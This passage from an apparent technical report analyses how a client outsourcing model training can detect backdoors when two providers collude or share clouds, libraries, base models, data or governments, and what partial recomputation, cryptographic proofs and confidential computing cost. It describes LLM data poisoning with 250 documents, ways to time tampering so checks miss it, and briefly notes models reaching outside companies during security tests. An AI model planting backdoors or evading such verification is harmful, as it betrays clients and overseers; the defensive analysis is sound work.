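When two providers collude, the chance q of detecting a shared backdoor may be close to zero if the client only compares their models. A reward for reporting can then be more effective than a larger deposit. Under the Traitor's contract, a provider that would gain g from the backdoor does better by reporting it if the deposit D exceeds c + a + g. Suppose that training costs c = $40,000, the arbiter charges a = $120,000, and the two providers would split the $500,000 gain equally, so g = $250,000. The deposit would then have to exceed $410,000. If the leader gave up nearly the whole gain to keep its partner quiet, the deposit would have to be about $660,000. Both figures assume that the arbiter is certain to confirm a true report.

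### Cases that contracts cannot reach

If one owner controls both providers in Dong and colleagues' game, neither provider has a reason to betray the other. The owner considers only the combined payoff, which is 200 for returning the same wrong result twice and 40 for honest work. Reporting one of its own companies would cost it 230. Dong and colleagues exclude this case by modelling each provider as a separate company with its own interests.

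A state could order both providers to plant the same backdoor, forbid them to report it and reimburse any deposit they lose. The providers would then weigh the client's penalties against the state's, and the state can threaten more than a loss of money.

The Prisoner's contract does not discourage an intruder who breaks into both companies, because the intruder has no deposit at stake. The contract treats deliberate and accidental faults alike, so it would punish the providers if their results differed from the arbiter's, which gives them a reason to improve their security.

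Contracts also fail when no arbiter can confirm the fraud. If the client asked only for a model with a certain accuracy, the arbiter has no prescribed computation to repeat and has to judge the finished model. It would miss the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe.

### Reputation and repeated business

A provider that expects more work would lose future profits V as well as its deposit D if it were exposed, so the condition becomes D + V > (1 − q)G / q. With the same gain of $500,000 and q = 0.3, a provider that would lose $1.2 million in future profits needs no deposit at all. A large cloud company would probably lose far more than that, so its reputation may protect clients better than any contract they could negotiate. Reputation offers less protection against a company that is about to close or can easily start again under a new name.

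Formal reputation scores can be a much weaker deterrent. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) multiplies a participant's base pay by a score between 0.8 and 1.2. Falling from the highest score to the lowest would cut the participant's pay by a third, and eight successful rounds would restore the score.

A dishonest provider can also use its earnings from honest work to cover its fines. Belenkiy and colleagues calculate how often a malicious provider can return wrong results without running out of money. If the client catches half of the wrong results and the fine is ten times the fee, the provider can still cheat on up to 18% of its jobs, and an attacker needs to cheat on only one to put a backdoor in a particular client's model.

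Repeated business can help providers collude, because the prospect of future jobs together replaces a binding contract. In Dong and colleagues' game with the numbers above, a provider that betrays its partner earns 170 once instead of 100. If the partner then refuses ever to collude again, the betrayer earns only 20 on each later job. Colluding is therefore the better choice if the same two providers have at least a 47% chance of working together again after each job. Belenkiy and colleagues' remedy is to draw a new group of providers at random for every job, which requires a market with many providers.

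## How independent real providers are

The contracts in the previous section deter collusion only between providers with separate owners and interests. Most practical experience with whether real companies meet that condition comes from privacy systems. Since 2020, several organisations have protected people's data on the assumption that two server operators will not collude.

### Splitting a report between two servers

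Most of these systems use Prio, a technique that Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh published in 2017. Suppose a phone reports a 1 if it showed its owner a health warning and a 0 if it didn't. The phone picks a random number r below some fixed p, sends r to one server, and sends the report minus r (modulo p) to the other. With p = 97 and r = 60, a report of 1 becomes 60 and 38, which add up to 98, or 1 modulo 97. Each of these two shares looks random on its own. Each server adds up the shares it gets from all phones, and the sum of the two totals (modulo p) is the number of warnings.

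Apple and Google's *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA)* (2021) describes how this worked in the United States during the COVID-19 pandemic. Apple and Google received the encrypted shares from phones, removed identifying details such as internet addresses, and passed them on. The National Cancer Institute, a government body, ran one of the two adding servers, and the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), a nonprofit, ran the other. A third organisation, MITRE, combined the totals for the health authorities.

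The white paper simply assumes that the two operators will not collude. Geoghegan (2022), in *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics*, explains this to mean that no single organisation controls both servers. The cryptography needs a stronger assumption, because two separate organisations can still give each other copies of their files.

The system's second layer of protection would have been almost useless against collusion. Before splitting its report, each phone flipped each bit with probability 1/(e⁸ + 1), or about once in 3,000, so two colluding operators would have recovered each bit correctly 99.97% of the time. They would still have needed help from Apple or Google to learn whose reports these were.

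The designers put the two servers on different clouds, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud, so that no single cloud company could reassemble the shares. According to Geoghegan, this took significant extra effort. A program on Amazon's cloud had to exchange credentials four times to read a file on Google's, and every account involved was another chance to leave a security hole. Google still collected reports from Android phones and hosted one of the servers. But on its cloud it could have read only one share of each report, from which it could have learned nothing. When two providers are connected, the client needs to know whether the connection gives anyone access to both sides.

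Apple and Google shut down exposure notifications in September 2023, as WeHealth's *Exposure Notifications* records.

### Reputation as the guarantee in Firefox

The following month, Mozilla announced that it would use the same technique to collect performance data from its browser, Firefox. One share goes to Divvi Up, a service run by ISRG, and the other to a server run by Mozilla (Pitman, 2023, *Divvi Up is providing privacy-preserving metrics for Firefox*). Both return their totals to Mozilla.

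Mozilla wants the data, runs one of the servers, and chose the operator of the other. A user who doesn't trust Mozilla has to rely entirely on ISRG. Mozilla's *Built for Privacy* (2023) accepts this and argues that ISRG has staked its reputation on running the service faithfully, so it would have a strong incentive to refuse if Mozilla asked it to cheat. Mozilla makes the same argument for Fastly, which it hired for a related system that hides where data comes from.

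Reputation is useful only if clients judge it correctly. Mozilla also offered Firefox users Onerep, a service that promised to remove their details from people-search websites. In March 2024, the news site KrebsOnSecurity revealed that Onerep's founder had created dozens of such websites and still ran at least one (*Mozilla Says It's Finally Done With Two-Faced Onerep*, 2025). Mozilla said it was winding down the partnership, but was still promoting Onerep more than a year later. Onerep had no part in the data-sharing system, and the case is no reason to doubt ISRG. But it shows that even an organisation that takes privacy seriously can choose a partner with a serious conflict of interest.

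Funding can raise similar questions even when the funder has no control. ISRG's *Divvi Up Receives Funding from Internet Society Foundation and Meta* names Meta, a large collector of personal data, as one of the project's supporters. Nothing suggests that Meta can see any shares, but a user judging ISRG's independence would want to know about this funding.

In an earlier version of its service, ISRG left subscribers to find the second operator themselves. Customers who outsource training would also benefit from choosing the second provider themselves, because the first provider then can't pick one it has close ties to.

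### What the draft internet standard assumes

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, is turning this design into a common protocol. According to *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026), users keep their privacy as long as at least one of the two servers is honest. The total is certain to be right only if both are honest, since either server can change it by any amount.

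Geoghegan and colleagues note that the two operators can defeat privacy together "purposefully or accidentally". In their example of an accident, both operators store unencrypted shares with the same cloud storage company, which can then reconstruct every report. The operators may not know this is possible. The draft includes an instruction to avoid such shared dependencies but no procedure for finding them.

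An outsider can check some of the conditions for independence, such as who owns the operators and which clouds they say they use. ISRG also published its server code for the pandemic system. But outsiders can't tell from it whether an operator is running exactly that code, or whether an employee has copied the shares and sent them to the other operator.

The results don't reveal collusion either. If both operators pooled their shares, the totals would be the same and no user would notice. When two models have the same backdoor, the failure is just as hard to notice. The privacy systems are more exposed in one respect, because operators that kept their shares could pool them years later, after a merger or a change of management, whereas providers that want to plant matching backdoors have to coordinate before they deliver the models.

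### Counting a shared supplier as one party

Some researchers account for the shared supplier in their security proofs. In *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware*, Nawaz, Gulati and colleagues designed Otak, a system in which two clouds run a machine-learning model together without either seeing the model or the user's data. They tested it on Microsoft Azure and AWS. Each cloud uses secure processors, which are meant to keep their contents hidden even from the machine's owner.

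If both clouds bought those processors from the same manufacturer, any backdoor it had put in them would be in both clouds. Otak therefore uses processors from three manufacturers at each cloud and splits the secret work among them. Under its security definition, the data should stay secret even if an attacker controls one cloud's ordinary machines and one manufacturer's processors at both clouds.

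Nawaz and colleagues still have to assume that the two clouds don't collude and that both follow the protocol. But any client can use their way of counting, in which a supplier that serves both providers is one party that can corrupt both. The client then has to decide whether it trusts that supplier. They also list rogue administrators, hackers and government agencies as people who might get into a cloud company's systems without its agreement. Each of these could get into two companies.

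### Owners and investors

The companies that train the largest models have many financial ties. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, studied three partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google each with Anthropic. According to the FTC, the partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment combined. The cloud companies received equity, some rights to revenue, and some rights to be consulted or exercise control. They also gained access to sensitive information, which can include the developer's models and training methods. All three cloud companies also develop their own AI models.

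A client that hired Google and Anthropic to check each other would be pairing Anthropic with one of its investors. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examines how such partnerships could affect competition. It states that it did not assess whether anyone had acted illegally, and it did not look for tampering with models. The report is evidence that these partnerships create ways for one company to learn about or influence another, but most investors have much better uses for them than putting a backdoor in one client's model.

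Later deals have connected the rivals further. In November 2025, Microsoft, which held about 27% of OpenAI, announced that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. On the same day, Nvidia, whose chips both developers use, announced that it would invest up to $10 billion. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a funding round that included Amazon, already a major investor in Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic compete hard, and neither Microsoft nor Amazon controls both, but a client would be wrong to treat them as unconnected.

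For the smaller companies that mostly do fine-tuning, common control is a more realistic danger than a common minority investor. Two brands can belong to one holding company, which a client can usually find out from company registers. It is harder to discover that one provider subcontracts its work to the other, or that both resell a third company's service.

### Data centres and chips

Two providers with different owners often rent their computers from the same cloud company. Anthropic trains many of its models on AWS, and in November 2025 OpenAI announced a seven-year, $38 billion agreement to use AWS too. Under a deal with Microsoft, Anthropic also committed to buy $30 billion of computing on Azure, where OpenAI had trained its models for years.

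A cloud company that hosts both providers could in principle alter both training runs. It could also interfere more subtly with RTTD, the method by Jia and colleagues that repeats secretly chosen stretches of training. If the cloud runs both the primary server and a checking server, it could see when the client sends out a stretch for repetition and warn the primary server without any help from the other provider.

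The client can ask the two providers to use different clouds, but a provider may not be free to agree. According to the FTC, more than one of the partnerships it studied between cloud companies and AI developers restricted the developer's dealings with other cloud companies, and switching between specialised AI chips can take a long time.

Different clouds may use the same chips and the same software to manage them. In July 2025, the security company Wiz described a flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, which many cloud services use to let customers' programs run on Nvidia chips. A customer could use a three-line file to take over the machine, including other customers' data and models on it. Wiz did not report a break-in, and Nvidia fixed the flaw. Before the fix, an intruder could have used the same method against two otherwise unrelated providers.

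An outage in November 2025 showed how hard such dependencies are to see from outside. A configuration file at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, grew too large and crashed the company's software. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude became unavailable to many users at the same time. Few users who kept one as a backup for the other could have known that both depended on Cloudflare. The fault was accidental and affected access to the models but not their training.

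### Software libraries

Most providers train with PyTorch, a free library that relies on many smaller packages. For five days in December 2022, anyone who installed the preview version of PyTorch on Linux in the usual way also received a malicious package. According to PyTorch's notice, an attacker had uploaded it to a public index under the name of a genuine component, torchtriton, and the installer gave priority to the public copy. The package collected private keys and other files and sent them to the attacker.

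Two providers that installed the preview that week would both have run the malicious code, even if they had no contact with each other. This package stole files and did not change any models. But code that can read a user's private keys can usually also edit that user's training script, so the same route could have delivered a backdoor.

An attacker using the name Jia Tan took about two years to get into XZ Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems. Jia Tan did useful work on the project, became one of its maintainers, and in early 2024 released versions with a hidden way into the computers that used them. An engineer named Andres Freund found it that March, before the bad versions had reached most systems, because remote logins on his machine were taking half a second longer than they should. The case did not involve machine learning, but it suggests that an attacker who wants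 to corrupt many organisations may find it easier to corrupt one component they all use than to bribe any of them.

### Base models and training data

Fine-tuning companies mostly offer the same few families of open-weight models, such as Llama and Qwen. Two providers that start from the same poisoned weights can return models with the same backdoor, unless the client gives them different base models.

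Different base models may still have learned from the same web pages. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined image collections that consist of lists of web addresses. The owners of some addresses had let them expire, so anyone who bought them could decide what later users of the list would download. They did not poison the data, but calculated that $60 would have been enough to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million.

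Far fewer documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor in a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents worked about equally well on models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger models had trained on far more clean text. When triggered, the backdoor only made the model produce gibberish. It is uncertain how well this result extends to backdoors that are more useful to an attacker, or to models that go through further safety training. But if 250 documents are enough, two developers who collect text from the same websites could pick up the same backdoor without sharing a dataset.

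### Subcontractors

AI developers also use outside companies to label data and test models. Scale AI prepared training data for several competing developers, including Google and OpenAI. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion and hired its chief executive. Reuters then reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to take its work elsewhere. Nobody suggested that Scale had tampered with anyone's data. Still, a company that labels data for two developers could mislabel it for both, and a competitor may buy that company halfway through a contract.

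Developers may also share testing contractors. In 2026, models from Meta and Google reached outside companies during tests that both developers ran with the security firm Irregular. Sharing a contractor makes a common cause plausible but doesn't prove one. The incidents concern how models behaved during testing and are not evidence that anyone interfered with training. If a client hires one firm to examine both providers' models, a mistake or a dishonest employee at that firm can spoil both results.

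### Governments

The clearest precedent for one party secretly influencing two suppliers comes from encryption machines. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold them to more than 120 countries. In February 2020, the *Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported that the US Central Intelligence Agency and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970 and weakened many of its machines so that the agencies could read customers' messages. That November, SRF reported that Omnisec, a smaller Swiss competitor, had also sold manipulated devices and had links to US intelligence.

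If that second report is right, a customer that distrusted Crypto AG and also bought from Omnisec would have faced the same adversary through both suppliers, even though they had different owners and products. Choosing suppliers from two countries might not have helped much, since two governments had bought Crypto AG together.

Governments can also act openly, through law. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act allows the government to order a company to maintain a technical means of accessing data, and the company is forbidden to reveal the order. In February 2025, the *Washington Post* reported that Apple had received such an order covering its customers' encrypted backups. Soon afterwards, Apple withdrew its strongest cloud storage encryption from British users.

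These powers concern access to information, and it is unclear whether any of them would cover an order to plant a backdoor in a client's model. But the British case shows that a government can secretly demand a weakness in a product, and that a company under such an order may be unable to warn its clients. A client whose likely adversary is a criminal can reasonably ignore this risk. A client that fears a particular state should choose at least one provider outside that state's reach.

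There is no publicly documented case of two training providers planting a backdoor together, on their own initiative or under orders. This is limited reassurance, because few clients compare two providers and those who do would probably miss a matching backdoor. The cases in this section show that shared dependencies exist and sometimes fail, but we can't infer from them how often such failures would lead to matching backdoors.

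### Separate makers, same mistakes

Separate teams tend to make mistakes in the same places, even when they have no ties to each other. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. They examined a proposal to make safety-critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions, and taking a vote on the output. The vote protects the system only if the versions rarely fail together.

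Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They used the same specification but worked separately. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million test inputs. Six versions never failed, and all but four were right more than 99.9% of the time.

Given the programs' individual failure rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times if the failures had been independent, but this happened 1,255 times. Some inputs were harder than others, and several programmers had mishandled the same awkward geometry without copying each other.

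Language models show a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, random wrong guesses would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models also made similar errors across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

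Two honest models can make the same mistakes without either having a backdoor. These shared mistakes can help a client that compares two providers, because the models disagree less often and the client gets fewer false alarms. But they can hurt a client that takes agreement as a sign that an answer is right. They also hurt a client that asks a third model to judge a dispute, since that model may favour the provider whose mistakes resemble its own. Goel and colleagues found that language models give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

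Knight and Leveson kept their programmers apart and still got ten times as many joint failures as would be expected if the programs failed independently. Separate companies that use the same libraries and chips, and much of the same data, are unlikely to do better.

### What a small correlation does

A short calculation shows why this matters for tampering. Suppose each provider has a probability p = 0.05 of being corrupt, for whatever reason. The figure is invented. If the two are independent, the chance that both are corrupt is p² = 0.0025, or one pair in 400. If corruption in one has a correlation of ρ with corruption in the other, the chance becomes

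p² + ρ · p · (1 − p).

With ρ = 0.2, the probability that both providers are corrupt is 0.0025 + 0.2 · 0.0475 = 0.012, nearly five times the 0.0025 for independent providers. Dividing by p = 0.05 gives the probability that the second provider is corrupt if the first one is, which rises from 5% to 24%.

| Correlation (ρ) | Both corrupt | Second corrupt, if the first is | Both corrupt, if at least one is |
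|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 24% | 13.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 52.5% | 35.6% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% | 100% |

The last column gives an upper limit on c from the earlier calculation of overall detection, where c is the share of attacks that involve collusion. The true share may be lower because two corrupt providers may have planted different backdoors.

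A rare common cause is enough to produce a correlation of 0.2. Suppose there is a 1% chance that some shared component corrupts both providers, and each provider also has a separate 4% chance of being corrupt. Each is then corrupt about 5% of the time, and the correlation is about 0.2. The common cause accounts for nearly all of the 1.2% chance in the table that both are corrupt, since two separate 4% chances coincide in only 0.16% of cases.

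For the same reason, hiring more providers helps little. With three independent providers, the chance that all are corrupt would be 0.0125%. If all three are exposed to the same common cause, the chance is still slightly over 1%, hardly less than with two. The client would do better to find the shared component and remove it from one of the providers.

Nobody has measured ρ for real training providers, and there are too few known cases of tampering to estimate it reliably. The table is useful mainly as a warning against relying on the figure in its first row, which a client gets by squaring the chance that one provider is corrupt.

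### Questions for choosing a pair

A client can't prove that two providers are independent, but it can look for reasons they might not be. Some of this information is in public records, and the client will have to get the rest from the providers themselves.

- Who owns each provider, and does anyone with a large stake, a board seat or a right to be consulted appear on both lists?
- Did the client find the second provider itself, or did the first one recommend it?
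- Will each provider do the work itself? If it resells or subcontracts, who does the training?
- Which cloud, data centre and type of chip will each one use, and who has administrator access there?
- Which base model and public datasets will each one start from? A provider can send the hash of the exact files, so that the client can see whether they match.
- Which training libraries and versions will each one install, and did either provider update them shortly before the job?
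- Which outside firms will label data or test the model, and do any of them work for both providers?
- Which governments could give orders to each provider, and would it be allowed to tell the client?
- Does either provider know who the other one is? The client has no need to tell them, and a provider that wants to collude must first find its partner.
- Which of these answers could change before the job is finished, for instance through a takeover or a move to another cloud?

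## What a second provider costs

A second provider costs more than a second training run. The client also pays for the staff time to check whether the two providers are independent, and for moving data and weights, comparing the models, and negotiating and reviewing a second contract. A second company also gets the client's confidential data, which for some clients is the biggest drawback.

### Full and partial repetition

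If two providers charge the same price, doing the whole job twice doubles the training bill. Refereed delegation costs more because the providers must also produce identical results. Arun and colleagues put the total at between two and ten times the cost of an ordinary run.

RTTD, in which several servers repeat only some stretches of the training, adds

m · k · (n − 1)

training steps, where m is the number of repeated sub-runs, k is the number of steps in each, and n is the number of servers. In the example that Jia and colleagues use to illustrate the cost, training on CIFAR-10 consists of 45 sub-runs of 2,000 steps. (Their 200 epochs of about 400 steps would make 40, but this changes the percentages only slightly.) Repeating five sub-runs with three servers adds 5 · 2 / 45, or 22%, to the training bill. With 16 servers, as in the experiments that classified 99.6% of servers correctly,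 it adds 167%.

Jia and colleagues also plot these costs in dollars, using the prices of SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service. They multiply each percentage by the price of one full run, and a client can do the same with its own provider's price.

The 22% is less favorable than it looks. To identify one dishonest server among three, Jia and colleagues had each server do the same job five times, so every repeated sub-run needed 14 extra copies.

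| Servers | Extra copies of each repeated sub-run | Extra training for five sub-runs | What the client gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 11% | One distance, and no way to assign blame |
| 3 | 2 | 22% | Three distances, too few to form a cluster |
| 5 | 4 | 44% | Correct verdicts in a small test, using a substitute for the main statistical test |
| 8 | 7 | 78% | Over 95% accuracy if at least six servers are honest |
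| 3, each doing the job five times | 14 | 156% | The one dishonest server, in a single experiment |
| 16 | 15 | 167% | 99.6% accuracy with eight honest servers |

The client must then compare the models, on its own computers or on others it trusts. Jia and colleagues estimate that comparing models from n servers, with m repeated sub-runs and D batches of images, takes as much computation as (D/3) · n(n − 1)/2 · m training steps. With D = 100 and m = 5, that is 500 steps for three servers (0.6% of the training) and 20,000 steps for 16 servers (22%). The estimate counts the computation separately for every pair of models. A client that stores each model's Zest signature has to run each model only once, which reduces the 22% to about 3%.

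### What partial repetition buys

In the worst case, a provider can plant a lasting backdoor by tampering with a single step. A client that repeats five of 45 sub-runs then has a 5 in 45 chance of catching it, or 11%. If the provider has to tamper in s of the N sub-runs, the chance that the client repeats at least one of them is

1 − C(N − s, m) / C(N, m),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For s = 5 and m = 5, this is 46%. Both figures assume that the client has an honest comparison server and that the comparison never misses tampering in a repeated sub-run.

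| Sub-runs repeated, out of 45 | Chance of catching tampering in one sub-run | Chance of catching tampering in five | Extra training, 3 servers | Extra training, 16 servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 11% | 4% | 33% |
| 5 | 11% | 46% | 22% | 167% |
| 10 | 22% | 73% | 44% | 333% |
| 20 | 44% | 96% | 89% | 667% |
| 45 | 100% | 100% | 200% | 1,500% |

Jia and colleagues expect that attackers would have to tamper repeatedly but don't measure how many sub-runs that would take, so a client can't tell which column to rely on.

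Tampering near the end is the most dangerous because little honest training follows it. A client could always repeat the last sub-run and choose the other four at random. The chance of checking any other sub-run would fall only from 11% to 9%. A provider that knew this rule could tamper in the second-to-last sub-run instead, but its backdoor would have to survive 2,000 steps of honest training.

### A fine-tuning job at 2026 prices

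Suppose a company wants to fine-tune Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight language model, on 20,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. Training on every document three times makes 60 million tokens. In November 2026, Fireworks AI, which trains and runs open-weight models for clients, charged $4.103 per million training tokens for this model, so the job would cost $246.

Its competitor Together AI bills for training tokens times epochs, plus validation tokens times the number of evaluations, according to its *Fine-Tuning Pricing*. With three evaluations on a million tokens, the client would pay for 63 million. CostBench's *All Together AI Fine-tuning Plans & Pricing*, a second-hand source last checked in May 2026, lists a rate of $1.50 per million tokens for low-rank adaptation (LoRA) of models this size. LoRA is a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on, called an adapter, and leaves the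 base model unchanged. If Together AI offers the same Qwen model, the job would cost about $95. CostBench also reports no minimum spend, but Together AI's documentation contradicts this, so the client should get a quote before relying on the rate.

At these prices, repeating a Fireworks AI run on Together AI raises the total bill by 38%, and repeating a Together AI run on Fireworks AI raises it by 260%.

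Repeating only part of such a small job saves less than the formula suggests. Together AI charges at least $4 for most fine-tuning jobs, so at $1.50 per million tokens, a job under 2.7 million tokens still costs $4. If the client divides the training into 45 sub-runs of 1.3 million tokens each, five repetitions cost $20 instead of $10. If Together AI is also the primary provider, its 45 jobs cost $180 instead of $90. However, a client that discovers tampering partway through a job can stop it and pay only for the completed steps.

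Moving the results costs almost nothing with LoRA. According to Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), Together AI returns an adapter file that the client can copy to its own machines. If the file is 200 megabytes, downloading it after each of 45 sub-runs adds up to 9 gigabytes. With full fine-tuning, the client would download all 27 billion weights each time, which at two bytes per weight is 54 gigabytes per sub-run and 2,430 gigabytes in total. If the provider charged $0.09 per gigabyte, the downloads would cost $219, nearly as much as the training.

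The largest cost is probably the second contract. If a lawyer and a security specialist spend a total of 80 hours reviewing the provider at $125 an hour, the review costs $10,000, about a hundred times as much as the second training run. If the client sends 100 such runs to the same two providers, the review costs $100 per run.

### How the sum changes for a large run

A 30-day run on 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips takes 720,000 GPU-hours. Fireworks AI charges $8.00 per hour for an H100, which puts the run at $5.76 million. Wyse's *together ai*, a third-party price list, gave Together AI's cluster price as $3.49 and up in April 2026, which puts the same run at $2.5 million or more. A client of this size would negotiate a discount from these list prices.

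| Item | Fine-tuning job | Large run |
|---|---|---|
| First run | $246 | $2.5 million at $3.49 an hour, or $5.8 million at $8.00 |
| Second full run | $95 | $2.5 million at the lower rate |
| One other provider repeating 5 of 45 sub-runs | $20, because of the minimum charge | $279,000 at the lower rate |
| Contract and security review (assumed) | $10,000 | $10,000 |

For the large run, the review adds little to the total cost, even if it costs ten times as much. Most of the money goes to computing, so the client has a strong reason to repeat only part of the computation. With 16 servers, however, repeating five sub-runs would cost $4.2 million, more than a second full run.

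Choosing a provider for its location can also raise the price. Fireworks AI charges 50% more for deployments restricted to one region. If that surcharge applied to the training, an H100 would cost $12 an hour.

Whether any of this is worth paying depends on what a backdoor would cost the client. Let a be the chance that the first provider tampers with the job, g the increase in the chance of catching it, and L the loss from a backdoor that goes undetected. A second provider that costs C is worth hiring if

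a · g · L > C.

This estimate uses a = 0.1%, which is a guess, and g = 0.855, the earlier figure for a detector that catches 95% of independent attacks when a tenth of attacks involve collusion. For a single fine-tuning job, C is about $10,095, so the second provider pays for itself only if a backdoor would cost more than $11.8 million. If the client spreads the cost of the review over 100 jobs, the threshold falls to about $227,000.

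### A second company with the data

A second provider makes it easier to trust the model but harder to keep the data secret. The client needs at least one honest provider to catch tampering, but it needs both to be honest and have good security to keep its data confidential. If each provider independently has a 1% chance of leaking the data, the chance of a leak is about 2% with two providers and 15% with 16.

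Partial repetition does not reduce this risk in Jia and colleagues' experiment. Their sub-runs of 2,000 steps cover about five epochs, so every comparison server needs the complete dataset. Shorter sub-runs would expose less data. If the client divided the fine-tuning job's three epochs into 45 sub-runs, each would use a fifteenth of the documents. A provider that repeated five sub-runs would see at most a third of the documents, as long as the client fixed their order and sent only those needed.

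Fireworks AI advertises that it retains no data by default and lists security certifications including SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001. A security review should check whether the retention promise covers training data, which a provider must store at least while the job runs. Such certifications cover how a company protects information, but don't show whether it trained a model as instructed.

Cryptography can hide the data from the providers, but the methods are expensive and have assumptions of their own. One method, used in Otak, splits the data between two clouds that compute on it together. Nawaz and colleagues found that the best earlier systems of this kind sent more than 6 gigabytes between the clouds to classify a single input with ResNet-32, a 32-layer network. Otak reduced the combined cost of computing and networking by a factor of 5.4 to 385. These figures are for using a finished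 model, and training one takes far more computation. The two clouds also carry out one computation jointly, so neither provides an independent result to check the other.

A third provider can restore the check. *TrustDDL*, by Nikiel, Mirabi and Binnig, describes a system in which the client splits every number into two shares in three different ways and gives each provider one share from each split. The providers do each calculation redundantly, and the honest ones keep the results that agree most closely. Training therefore continues correctly even if one provider returns false results, and no provider can read the data alone. But any two of them can reconstruct it, so the client still has to assume that no two of them collude. The client must also prepare fresh random numbers for every multiplication in the training, which is a lot of work for a client that outsourced training because it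 lacks computing power.

### Recomputing random sub-runs

A client with a computer it trusts can repeat some sub-runs there. If the training is exactly reproducible, repeating each one once is enough, and checking five of 45 sub-runs adds 11% to the computing. The chances of catching tampering are the same as in the table above, but the client doesn't need any other provider to be honest.

If the training is not reproducible, the client has to learn how much honest results vary. It could repeat each chosen sub-run five times to get ten distances between models it knows were trained honestly and five between those models and the provider's. RTTD's statistical test could then reach a p-value as low as 0.0007, below the threshold of 0.01. This would add 56% to the computing, a third of what 16 servers would use. Jia and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

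Recomputation makes most sense when the client's trusted computer can manage a few sub-runs but not the whole job.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

A provider can attach a cryptographic proof that it carried out each training step on the agreed data and weights. The client can check the proof in seconds or less, and the guarantee doesn't depend on any other company. But the proof is difficult to produce. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is harder to prove than using a finished model because it runs for a long time, each step depends on the last, and many steps involve randomness.

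Kaizen, a 2024 system, was an early attempt to prove the training of deep networks. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an 11-layer image classifier. Jia and colleagues trained a VGG-11 on traffic signs for about 18,000 steps, which would take about six months to prove at that speed.

Newer proof systems are fast enough for some small fine-tuning jobs, because LoRA changes only a small part of the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that one of them, VeriLoRA, takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each training step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If each step covered 2,048 tokens, the 60 million tokens in the fine-tuning example would make about 29,300 steps. For a model with 13 billion parameters, half the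 size of the one in the example, proving those steps would keep one GPU busy for 84 days and cost $7,000 to $16,000 at $3.49 to $8.00 an hour.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 seconds per step of 2,048 tokens for the smaller of two adapters. At that rate, the 84 days would fall to less than six. A laptop checks the final proof in 181 milliseconds. But Xia and colleagues list the base model's size as not reported, so the comparison with VeriLoRA may be unfair.

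These costs are far above the $246 for training but close to the assumed $10,000 for reviewing a second provider. If a company sold proofs, one for a single small job might therefore cost about as much as a second provider. For the large run, a proof would cost billions of dollars at a factor of 1,000.

The client could ask for proofs of only a few randomly chosen steps, as in VeriML. This would reduce the proving work in proportion, but a provider that tampered with a single step would usually go undetected. Even a complete proof doesn't protect a client that supplies a poisoned base model or dataset. The provider also sees the client's data, since the proof hides it only from outsiders.

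The fastest recent proofs certify a finished model's test performance rather than its training. In Liang and colleagues' system, the provider commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses test data, and the provider proves how well the model scores on it. Proving the main operations takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, regardless of how long the training took. A backdoored model would pass, just as it would pass an ordinary accuracy test.

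### Confidential computing

Confidential computing relies on hardware instead. The training program runs inside a secure processor, like those in Otak, and the processor signs a report identifying the program. The client checks this report before sending its data. Nvidia has offered this protection on its data-centre GPUs since the H100.

Confidential computing is much cheaper than a proof of training. Nawaz and colleagues cite a system that runs trained models inside protected hardware with a slowdown of less than 20%. The same overhead on GPU training would add less than $50 to the $246 job, but that system used CPUs and did no training. Confidential computing also hides the data from the provider, which neither a proof of training nor a second provider does.

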